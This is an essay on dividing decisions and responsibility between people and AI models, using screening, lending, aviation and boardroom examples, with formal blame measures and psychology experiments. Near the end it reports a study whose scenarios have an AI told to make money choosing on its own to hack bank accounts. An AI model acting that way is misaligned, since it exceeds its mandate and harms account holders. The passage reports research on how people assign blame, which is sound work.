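In screening, a missed handover gives no sign that anything has gone wrong. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes a design closer to full triage than the Swedish one. The model alone decides the cases it classifies with certainty, about 38% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 6.7 for ordinary double reading. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid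 AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* shows the images of a woman with an early, non-invasive cancer whom the model would have cleared with certainty. No radiologist would have seen her images, and the nearly identical detection rates would not have revealed the mistake.

The Swedish procedure reduces this danger because a radiologist looks at every image. But a wrongly low score still weakens the check, because it removes the second reader and gives the remaining one a reason to expect to find nothing. The researchers intended the score to influence the reader's expectations, and Imaging Technology News (2025) quotes their aim of introducing "a beneficial bias". The trial's results suggest that the bias may well be beneficial on average, but it works against a woman whose score is wrong.

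The bank's problem is closer to the one in screening, because the officer cannot take over an application she doesn't know about. The applicant can sometimes force a late handover by using his right to human intervention, but only if he knows a model decided his case.

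## Equal partnership by deciding each case together

Under triage, the applicant can at least find out whether the officer or the model decided his case. For a joint decision, the bank can use a formula, count votes, send disagreements to a third person, or let the officer and the model work through the file together. Some of these procedures make the outcome much easier to explain than others.

### A formula learned from past cases

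In the earlier example of a combined score, the bank chose how much weight to give the officer. It could instead estimate that weight from her record. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) describes a method for doing this, which Huang and colleagues list as representative of joint cooperation. The person gives an answer without saying how sure she is, and the model gives a probability for each option.

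The method first calibrates the model's probabilities. It then uses past cases to estimate how often the person gives each answer when a particular option is right. In a new case, it multiplies the model's probability for each option by how often she gives her present answer when that option is right, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If m(j) is the model's probability for option j, and L(j) is how often she gives this answer when j is right, the combined probability of j is

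P(j) = L(j)m(j) / Σₖ L(k)m(k),

where the sum covers all the options.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested this on two collections of images. In one, people mislabelled 4.62% of the images and a model mislabelled 6.10%, but the combination mislabelled only 2.85%. In the other, harder collection, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%, respectively. For one picture of a bear, the person answered "dog" and the model gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The formula combined the two and gave "bear" a probability of 0.74.

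In the loan case, suppose the officer says "approve" for 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. She says "approve" for our applicant, but the model puts the probability of a bad loan at 0.75. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 for a good loan and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 for a bad one. After rescaling, the chance of a good loan is 57%, so a bank that follows the likelier option approves him. If the model's probability of a bad loan were 0.85, the chance of a good loan would fall to 41% and the bank would refuse him. The bank overrules the officer's approval when the model's probability of a bad loan is above 0.80.

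Neither party chose that line. It equals the officer's accuracy with other applicants, so it would be 0.90 if she had been right 90% of the time. A man could therefore lose his loan because of mistakes she made about other people last year, even though she was right about him.

But people chose what goes into the formula. Someone at the bank decided to approve any loan that was more likely to be good than bad, which would be reckless for most lenders. If the bank instead requires a 90% chance of repayment, the model's estimate of the risk of a bad loan has to be 10% or less for approval on that estimate alone. The officer's approval raises that limit to about 31%, which is still too low for our applicant to get the loan.

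Someone also has to decide how to measure the officer's record. Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten labelled cases can be enough to set up the formula. With so few, the starting assumptions matter a lot, and they assume that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training data. They also offer a version that needs no correct answers, which might appeal to a bank that never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This version infers the correct answers from the person's and the model's answers, so the officer's measured reliability would depend partly on how often her answers matched the model's.

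The managers can explain and defend these choices, and the calculation for each applicant fits on one line. In that respect, a fixed formula is easier to account for than an officer's private judgment.

### An outcome that neither party picked

Now suppose that the bank has three options, and the officer again says "approve".

| | Approve | Approve with conditions | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability that this option is right | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
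| How often the officer says "approve" when it is right | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.075 | 0.180 | 0.0225 |
| Combined probability | 27% | 65% | 8% |

The model alone would refuse the applicant and the officer would approve him outright, but the formula results in approval with conditions, such as finding a guarantor. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two options, a human-AI team can select one that neither party first proposed.

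The result is quite sensible, because the officer often says "approve" when conditions would have been right, and the model gave conditions almost as high a probability of being right as refusal. But if the applicant asks why he needs a guarantor, the officer can only tell him why she thought he didn't need one. The bank can show him the multiplication, but nobody there considered whether a guarantor made sense for this man.

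A bank could avoid this by treating such an outcome as a proposal and asking someone to check it. The problem is milder with only two options, because when the officer and the model disagree, the bank still adopts an answer that one of them gave. The officer can give reasons for her answer, but if the bank adopts the model's, it has to explain the model's output, as it would if the model had decided alone.

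### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula assumes that, once we know whether a loan is good or bad, the officer's answer gives no further information about the model's. Kerrigan and colleagues say this is unlikely to hold exactly, though the dependence in their image data was fairly weak. The dependence could be strong in lending, because the officer and the model often work from the same file.

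Suppose the applicant's file wrongly lists someone else's default. The model puts the probability of a bad loan at 70%. The officer reads the same file and says "refuse", which she does for 80% of bad loans and 20% of good ones. The formula now puts the probability of a bad loan at 90% because it treats the two judgments as independent, but both relied on the same false record. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that such overlap reduces what an AI system can add, even for an ideal decision-maker who knows about the overlap and allows for it. Someone who ignores it can end up worse off than without the AI.

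The officer may also absorb the model's opinions over time. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone, then with an AI system, then alone again. While working with the AI, their confidence moved towards the AI's, even though they answered each question before seeing the AI's response. Some of the shift remained when they worked alone again. Their accuracy did not improve. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect on confidence.

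One group in the experiment made joint decisions under a rule that adopted the answer of whichever party was more confident. If a bank used that rule, the model could affect the outcome twice, through its own answer and through its gradual influence on the officer's confidence. An investigator looking at one file would see two separate ratings and might reasonably but wrongly treat them as independent. Having the officer rate each file before she sees the model's score keeps that score from affecting her rating, but it does not undo the influence of the previous five hundred.

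### Vetoes and second readers

A bank can also decide without using probabilities. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines several simple rules, including one that confirms a decision only if both parties agree and one that confirms it if either says yes. An ordinary vote adds little when there are only two voters. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a weighted vote between two parties can never be more accurate than the better of the two, because the one with the greater weight wins every disagreement.

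The choice between the other two rules greatly affects applicants. Suppose the officer and the model each refuse 10% of good applicants and approve 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Either party alone | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 19% | 1% |
| One approval is enough | 1% | 19% |

A cautious bank will prefer the rule that both the officer and the model must approve, which nearly doubles the number of good applicants it turns away. Each has a veto, so it is easy to find out whether the officer, the model or both refused a particular applicant. The managers have to answer for giving the model a veto.

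In medical screening, two readers can judge each image separately, and a third person, the arbiter, settles disagreements. A clinic can replace one reader with a model and keep a human arbiter. The model's opinion then counts as a separate reading, which it did not in the Swedish trial.

The arbiter has the final say on every image she sees, so disputed cases are again decided by a hierarchy, and she can answer for them if she has the time and information to judge properly. She never sees the errors on which the readers agree. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and each reader misses 20 of them. If the misses are independent, we would expect both readers to miss the same 4 women and to disagree about 32. If the radiologist and the model tend to overlook the same faint tumours, they might both miss 12 and disagree about only 16. The clinic would see half as many disagreements, which looks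 like an improvement, even though three times as many cancers went unnoticed.

The radiologist is accountable for her own reading of those 12 images, but not for how often the model misses the same things she does, because she sees only her own readings. Whoever replaced the second human reader with the model should have tested for that overlap, and should test again after each update.

A second-reader arrangement would probably have worked well for the loan applicant. The officer rated him a good risk and the model did not, so his file would have gone to a senior colleague.

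### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Arbitration takes time that people sometimes don't have. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Less than a minute before impact, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, signaled them to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS signaled its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instructions and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

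This conflict of orders shows what can happen when a human and a machine both have recognised authority over the same case and nobody has clearly settled which prevails. The controller had no display showing what TCAS had ordered. The Russian airline's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one. German investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The year before, two Japanese airliners had come close to colliding after a similar conflict of orders. TCAS works by fixed rules, however, and is not an AI model in the sense used here. The decision was also not a joint one, because the pilots chose which order to follow.

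The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, later made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under its procedures, a controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS stops being responsible for keeping that plane apart from others affected by the manoeuvre until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

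The machine's order takes priority under this rule, with good reason. The two TCAS units coordinate their orders to be compatible, whereas a controller who doesn't know about those orders can easily contradict them. A bank has no similar reason to give its model priority in every disagreement, because it has weeks rather than seconds to decide, and the officer may have seen payslips that the model never processed.

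Some people were still to blame despite the missing rule. The controller had been working two stations alone while a colleague rested, a practice that Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed him, had tolerated for years. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide. The convictions came too late to protect the controller from personal blame. A man who lost his wife and two children in the crash had killed him in 2004.

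### A model with a vote

A group with more than two members can settle disagreements by majority. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an AI system an equal vote beside human experts. Twenty English teachers in China worked in pairs, and each pair formed a committee with the AI to rank three student essays. All three members reviewed the essays separately, presented their rankings, discussed them and voted. If no ranking had a majority, the committee would discuss it and vote again. A committee that failed twice would end without a result, but none did.

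The teachers valued the AI's opinions and thought it could make the result more objective, but it played a secondary role because it could not follow the discussion properly or build on what others had said. It was formally an equal but had little real influence, unlike the model that has no formal authority but controls an officer's decisions. The finding is probably out of date, because the AI filled in prepared templates and a hidden researcher chose when it spoke, while current language models can follow an argument and revise their position.

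The voting rule helps with accountability however clever the AI is. A majority of three needs two votes, so at least one teacher must have supported any result and can be asked to defend it. The formula in the three-option loan example doesn't guarantee this, and neither would a committee of one officer and two models, since the models could outvote her.

Companies have experimented with something similar on their boards. Zheng and colleagues mention Deep Knowledge, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that announced an AI board member in 2014. Later reports revealed that it was only an observer, because Hong Kong does not allow non-human directors. Tieto, a Finnish IT company, said in 2016 that an AI system would vote in its leadership team. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such announcements were partly marketing.

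The best-documented case of an AI voting on a board is in Kazakhstan. In October 2025 the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, which *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) calls a digital independent board member with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, board decisions since 2008 and other material the fund has accumulated. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Birchall also quotes a recruiter who knows of other boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote but calls this "very uncommon".

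The law firm Unicase's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) explains that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Unicase answers that this law does not determine who is eligible. Directors also may not delegate their work, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure its participation and perhaps sign its ballot when the board votes in writing. It is unclear whether SKAI counts towards a quorum. A director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke the rules, so Unicase advises investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a decision proves invalid.

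SKAI's vote probably doesn't change most decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it beside seven people, so it could affect a simple majority only if the seven were almost evenly divided. Even then, the people who voted for the decision could explain it. If SKAI voted the wrong way because someone had given it incomplete documents, that person or a manager could answer for the mistake.

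Most boards that use AI are more cautious. An Abu Dhabi investment company made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer, which can offer analysis but not vote. That keeps the decision with people but doesn't ensure that they think about it. Davison (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports a South African view that directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision may lose the legal protection that normally covers honest business judgments. Some legal scholars would give AI a larger role. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, reviews an article in which Zhaoyi Li argues that an AI agent could effectively serve in a decision-making role like a human director's. A legislature that accepted this would still have to decide who pays when such a director breaches its duties.

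### Does explanation cost responsibility?

A formula or a vote keeps the two judgments separate until the end, but in an involved interaction they mix as the officer and the software respond to each other. For example, the software might prompt the officer for details of the applicant's overtime pay, recalculate and suggest a smaller loan.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that this kind of exchange makes the decision easier to explain but responsibility for it harder to assign. Each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so the exchange breaks one large black box into several smaller ones, with an intelligible question and answer between them. But a longer exchange makes it harder to tell which contribution had the most effect. When the human acts only at the end, her effect is clear, because she either used the machine's output or didn't. Chiodo and colleagues call the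 trade-off "unavoidable" but still recommend involved interaction because it gives people more power to prevent harm.

The difficulty is real, but they argue for the trade-off informally. It doesn't follow from their mathematical definitions, and they report no experiment that measures it. They write that the effect of human inputs, even recorded ones, remains "potentially unknown", which is weaker than claiming that it can't be discovered.

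In the paper's own formal model, somebody could often work out which contribution made the difference. The machine in that model is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. Suppose the software asked the officer three yes-or-no questions, she answered "no" to each, and it refused the applicant a loan. With a complete log, the bank can rerun the case, changing one answer at a time. If the applicant gets the loan only when the bank changes her answer about overtime pay, that answer made the difference. Three fixed questions allow only eight combinations of answers, so the bank could try them all.

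Testing alternative answers quickly gets harder as the number of questions grows, since ten questions with two possible answers each allow 1,024 combinations. A different answer might also have led the software to a question that the officer never saw, and her account of how she would have answered it is weak evidence when given months later, after a complaint. A language model makes testing harder still because it may respond differently each time, and a free-text conversation has no short list of alternative answers to try. The claim is therefore much stronger for long, open conversations than for a structured exchange with a good log.

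It also depends on what "responsibility" means. Chiodo and colleagues are mainly concerned with tracing whose input caused the failure. But the bank can assign accountability in advance by deciding that the officer who signs a refusal must explain it and that a particular manager must correct it. The length of her conversation with the model doesn't change who signed, though it may affect whether blaming her is fair. A longer exchange can help settle that, because a log of the software's output and her replies is good evidence of what she knew. It is harder to judge an officer who saw only a red score and clicked "refuse", even though she is easy to identify, and Chiodo and colleagues warn against making such people scapegoats.

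More exchange doesn't guarantee a better explanation, either. They note that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement and may do little to change the output. Two hundred messages in which the officer mostly typed "ok" would be a poor explanation and a poor basis for assigning responsibility. A bank could improve both by replacing those messages with five well-chosen questions, recording the answers and naming someone to sign the result, so the trade-off can be avoided in at least some cases.

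### Judgments that nobody owns

Putting a person's name on a decision is of limited use if that person cannot defend it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the term *unowned judgment* for an evaluation, claim or decision that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to answer for. Unowned judgment is different from not knowing who contributed what. A person may have written every sentence herself using criteria the AI system supplied, or the system may have written most of the text to carry out her plan.

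Ye's main example is academic peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. A reviewer still owns her review if she forms her own view and has a model polish the wording, but not if she submits objections that a model generated and cannot say whether they are right. Ye accepts that a judgment can originate with the model. If a model finds a flaw in the paper, the criticism becomes the reviewer's own once she has checked it, agrees with it and can defend it.

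Rules about AI use can miss this distinction. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had two sets of rules for reviewers in 2026. One prohibited language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish language but limited their use for the assessment itself. The organisers used hidden prompts to detect violations of the stricter rules and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with those violations. Ye accepts that such rules help set boundaries. But detecting a model's involvement doesn't show which judgments the reviewer delegated or whether she could have defended them.

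For the same reason, Ye thinks that records of who contributed what are evidence about accountability but cannot settle it. Even a perfect replay of the loan conversation would show only which answer decided the result, not whether anyone at the bank believed that refusing the man was right.

Ye proposes *judgment ownership checkpoints*. An institution picks the judgments that matter most, and for each one a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. The checkpoints don't require anyone to keep every prompt. In peer review, the chosen judgments might be the assessments of a paper's novelty and main weaknesses, and the final recommendation.

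A bank might put one checkpoint where the software decides how to treat missing information and another at the final outcome. Under the three-option formula, an officer would have to endorse the demand for a guarantor before it reached the applicant. If she couldn't see a reason for the demand, the bank would have found a judgment nobody had taken responsibility for in time to act on it.

The proposal doesn't say what happens if she declines to endorse the condition. If the bank sends it to the applicant anyway, her endorsement was a formality, and she could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision she didn't control. If her refusal stops it, she has a veto, and if she can also replace it with her own decision, she has the final say. That may be acceptable, since the model can still shape everything before she is asked to endorse. But reviewing thousands of routine loans this way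 would be expensive, and a bank might prefer to have a manager endorse the formula and its cut-off once, and check individual cases only when the results are odd.

Ye's short position paper doesn't test whether checkpoints work, and they could easily fail in the same way as other human reviews. Ye's second example, from journalism, suggests another obstacle. In interviews at Chinese newsrooms, Xiao and colleagues found that journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editing. Ye therefore wants institutions to let people disclose AI involvement without automatically losing credit. A loan officer would need similar protection to admit at a checkpoint that she doesn't understand the model's reason, especially if her manager counts how many files she closes.

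## Measuring each party's contribution and blame

A complete record of how the officer and the model reached a refusal could show how much each contributed, though it may not show who should answer for the decision. A bank or a court might then divide responsibility in the same proportions. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this. Psychologists have studied how people divide blame between a human and an AI system, and their results often differ sharply from what the formulas would give.

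### How much the officer adds to the model's output

Douer and Meyer measure a person's causal responsibility by how unpredictable her decisions remain to someone who already knows the model's output. They use *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. If X is the officer's decision and Y is the model's output, her share is

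H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the entropy of her decisions and H(X|Y) is the entropy left once we know the output. The remainder H(X|Y) equals the joint entropy of both minus that of the output, H(X,Y) − H(Y).

Suppose the model flags half of all applications for refusal, and the officer's decision matches its recommendation 90% of the time, whether or not it raises a flag. She then refuses half of the applicants too, so H(X) is one bit. For anyone who knows the recommendation, her decision has a 90% chance of going one way and a 10% chance of going the other, which leaves an entropy of

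−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

| How often her decision matches the model's | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

She gets a share of 0.47 for departing from the model on one file in ten because even occasional departures make her decisions much harder to predict. The share does not mean that she caused 47% of the wrong refusals.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system that classifies targets, in which the human always makes the final decision. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is. When the system can tell targets from other objects more than twice as well as she can, her share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. Her share is larger if she and the system's designers disagree about which errors are worse, because she then has a reason to overrule even an accurate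 system. The same would be true of a loan officer who worries more than the vendor does about turning away good applicants.

### Testing the measure on people

People are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the predictions with actual behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was sound or defective, with help from a system that showed a red or green signal. For half of the students, the two kinds of item looked more alike, which made the task harder. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly.

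| Student's task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The large miss came from students with the hard task and the stronger system, who overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. They would have done better by simply following its signals, so their larger share went with worse decisions.

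In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task, and the gap was almost the same: their predicted share was 12% and their measured share was 43%. These students also used a system that was just as good at telling defective items from sound ones but was set to miss almost no defects, so it wrongly flagged 65% of the sound items. They relied on this system much less, as predicted, and their measured share was 85%, against a prediction of 73%.

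Across the six conditions in both experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. This shows that the formula ranks situations well, but a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far too low. A bank that estimated its officers' shares from its model's accuracy, without looking at their decisions, could be badly wrong about the weaker officers.

### When agreement counts for nothing

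A more basic problem is that the formula can miss the officer's independent work. If she and the model work independently and are both always right, they will always agree. Anyone who knows the model's output can then predict her decision, so her share is zero. She gets the same score as a clerk who copies the model's answer, even if she read every payslip, had full power to decide and could defend each decision.

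This happens because the formula counts everything the two have in common as the model's contribution. If we swap them and measure how unpredictable the model is to someone who knows the officer's decisions, the model's share is also zero. By contrast, an officer who tossed a coin for every application would have a share of 1, because her decisions would be independent of the model's.

Douer and Meyer can reply that they measure a person's *unique* contribution. A bank with a perfect model would lose no accuracy by removing the officer, which would be useful to know when designing a lending process. But if the officer and the model had independently made the same mistake about an applicant, the model's mistake would be a poor reason to excuse the officer.

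The measure is also an average over many decisions made under stable conditions, so it cannot show how much the officer contributed to one man's refusal.

### Measuring a single past decision

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) examine human responsibility for single events. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its internal risk systems. The chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether people who ignore such a warning should always have to resign when things go wrong.

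For a single event they propose two separate measures, one of contribution and one of how reasonable the person's action was. The contribution measure compares three estimates of how likely the danger is: one from the system's information alone, one from the person's own information alone, and one that combines both correctly. Her share is

D(combined, system's) / [D(combined, system's) + D(combined, her own)],

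where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The closer the combined estimate is to her own, the larger her share.

In the worked example, the system's alert implies a 72% chance of a real problem, but the person's own observations imply only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The two distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so her share is 0.58/0.74, or about 79%. She dismisses the alert, and the problem turns out to be real.

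The other measure, e^(chosen − best), compares the expected payoff of her action with that of the best action available. At an 8% chance of a real problem, dismissing the alert had an expected payoff of 7.6, and accepting it had one of −8.4. She chose the better action, so she scores 1, the maximum, for reasonableness, even though she was wrong. This result is useful because it shows that someone can contribute most of the information behind a bad outcome without acting unreasonably.

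The scores for unreasonable actions are harder to interpret because they depend on the units used for the payoffs. Accepting the alert would have scored practically zero, but expressing the same payoffs in units ten times as large shrinks the gap from 16 to 1.6 and raises the score to 0.20. A bank could make an officer's mistake look more reasonable by counting losses in thousands of pounds instead of pounds.

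In the loan case, both measures would also understate the responsibility of an officer who never opened the payslips. She has no information of her own, so the combined estimate is the same as the model's and her share is zero. Refusing the man was the reasonable choice given only the model's score, so her decision also rates as fully reasonable. Neither measure counts her failure to look. An investigator would have to recalculate both using what she should have known, which no formula can determine.

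### Whether a choice could have changed the outcome

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the ordinary idea that a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. They then ask how close each party's choice came to meeting that condition. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own choice made the difference. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must switch before one supporter's vote matters, so each has a degree of 1/6.

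Suppose the bank lets either the officer or the model refuse a loan, and both refuse the applicant. If the officer had approved him, the model would still have blocked the loan, so her choice matters only if one other choice, the model's, also changes. The same is true of the model, so each scores 1/2. If instead the bank refuses a loan only when both refuse, either of them could have secured the loan by approving it, and each scores 1. The measure therefore gives a sensible answer when two errors were each enough for a refusal, even though neither would count as a cause under a literal but-for test.

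The measure also works for a weighted formula. In the earlier example, the model's score counts for 70%, the officer's rating counts for 30%, and an applicant needs a combined score of 60. The model scores the man at 30 and the officer rates him at 20. A high enough score from the model would have got him the loan despite her rating, so the model's degree is 1. A higher rating from her would have done so only if the model's score were also higher, so her degree is 1/2. If she had given him full marks, her degree would be zero.

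The degrees need not add up to 1. In the examples, they add up to 2 when both parties must refuse, and to 1.5 under the weighted formula. The degrees measure how critical each choice was, so a court that treated them as shares of the damages could charge for the same loss twice.

The formula is also a choice. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^N may sometimes fit our intuitions better, which would reduce each voter's degree of responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. The two formulas agree for one officer and one model, but give different results once the vendor, the data supplier and several managers are also involved.

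Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what she knows before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An officer who can refuse a loan alone, and who thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will refuse it too, has a degree of blame of 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for refusing it. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the model also refuses and 1 if it doesn't.

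This definition can take the unopened payslips into account, unlike Douer and Meyer's measures for single events. Chockler and Halpern note that in legal arguments, what a doctor should have known may matter more than what he actually knew. Their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so they do not offer it as an account of moral blame.

Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". Douer and Meyer object that this measure is of little use for designing a system, because it requires a known set of choices and a known outcome and ignores probabilities. When someone complains about a loan that the bank has already refused, the choices and outcome are known, so only the objection about probabilities matters much.

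### Causal models of human-AI teams

Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, designed their method of attributing responsibility specifically for humans working with AI. They consider a system like triage, except that a person who receives a case from the model also sees the model's output. They represent the system as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations describing how each part of a process affects the others, so they can ask what would have happened under a different arrangement.

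One way to assess an arrangement in which a human and an AI model share decisions is to measure how much it raises the chance of a wrong decision compared with leaving everything to people, then reduce that figure to account for cost savings. For a particular error, the test is whether a person deciding alone would also have made it.

| Would a person alone have made the error? | Did the model pass the case on? | Who is responsible |
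|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on |
| No | Either | The AI and whoever designed that mechanism |

The middle row is surprising, since passing the case on would have changed nothing. Schölkopf and Jin accept that it may seem counterintuitive, but they justify it by a standard of responsible AI, under which the system should always consider whether asking a human would help. Their method therefore uses this standard as well as the causal facts to assign responsibility. This makes the method more useful, because the standard is explicit and a regulator can question it.

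When the model keeps a case, the result is the same whether or not a person would have done better. The difficult question of what the person would have decided alone matters only for cases that reached her, where it separates her own mistakes from those the model's advice led her into. The definitions put mistakes caused by the advice in the bottom row, where she is not responsible, although Schölkopf and Jin's explanation of that row covers only cases the model should have passed on. An officer who let the model's bad score override clear payslips would then escape responsibility because she would have judged the man correctly by herself. That seems too lenient if she had the time and authority to trust her own reading.

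*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead divides responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages how much difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join in. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and either car stopping would have prevented the crash. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first car was more likely to prevent the crash by braking. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) of a crash even if both had braked.

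The same arithmetic applies to a version of the loan case. Suppose the vendor skipped a test that had an 80% chance of catching the model's fault, and the officer skipped a check of the payslips that had a 40% chance of revealing the mistake in the three minutes she had. The vendor's share of the wrong refusal is 0.64 and hers is 0.24. Now suppose the bank had allowed her twenty minutes, which raised the check's chance of revealing the mistake to 90%. Her share rises to 0.54 and the vendor's falls to 0.44.

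It is reasonable for the officer to answer for more when she could have done more. But the bank set the time limit, and it has no share of responsibility in either version because the calculation includes only the parties someone put into it. With a short time limit, the calculation shifts responsibility from the officer to the vendor and assigns none to the managers who imposed the limit.

Schölkopf and Jin raise a different objection to the Shapley value, that it can assign more blame to parties who contribute more to a task. In a bank, that could discourage an officer from taking on difficult files.

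### Who gets the blame in a human-AI team

The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments judged their own contributions quite accurately. Their answers also hint that contribution and responsibility are different. Students who did the hard task with the stronger system rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but gave 4.3 when asked whether a person using that system "remains responsible" for the classification. The questions were worded differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

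In four experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues gave 1,801 people scenarios in which a two-member lending team at a bank had made a harmful mistake. One member was a human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Participants were not told which member was at fault. They divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the first member.

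| Mistake | Whom participants judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first experiment) | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information | An employee | About 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | An employee | 64 | 55 |
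| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, people gave the human 7 to 14 points more blame when the teammate was an AI system. They did this even when they were the human being judged, although people usually try to deflect blame. The increase was as large for a trivial filing error as for a serious one.

The second experiment suggests that a little under half of the effect arose because people saw the human as more autonomous than the AI, meaning freer to decide. In the fourth experiment, beliefs about whether the teammate had a mind did not explain the effect.

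The results are consistent across the four experiments, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so readers cannot check the analyses against a plan fixed in advance. The participants judged written scenarios and had no job or money at stake. They had to split responsibility between the two team members and could not assign any to the vendor or the bank's managers. It is perhaps as striking that people still gave the AI system between a third and a half of the responsibility, since a machine cannot be held legally responsible.

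### When people blame the machine more

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found the opposite when they made clear that the AI system had chosen the harmful act. Participants rated the human and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, for scenarios in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts.

| Scenario | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
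|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of how much each party caused the loss followed the same pattern. Participants rated the human as more of a cause when the human had specified the crime, even though the AI carried it out.

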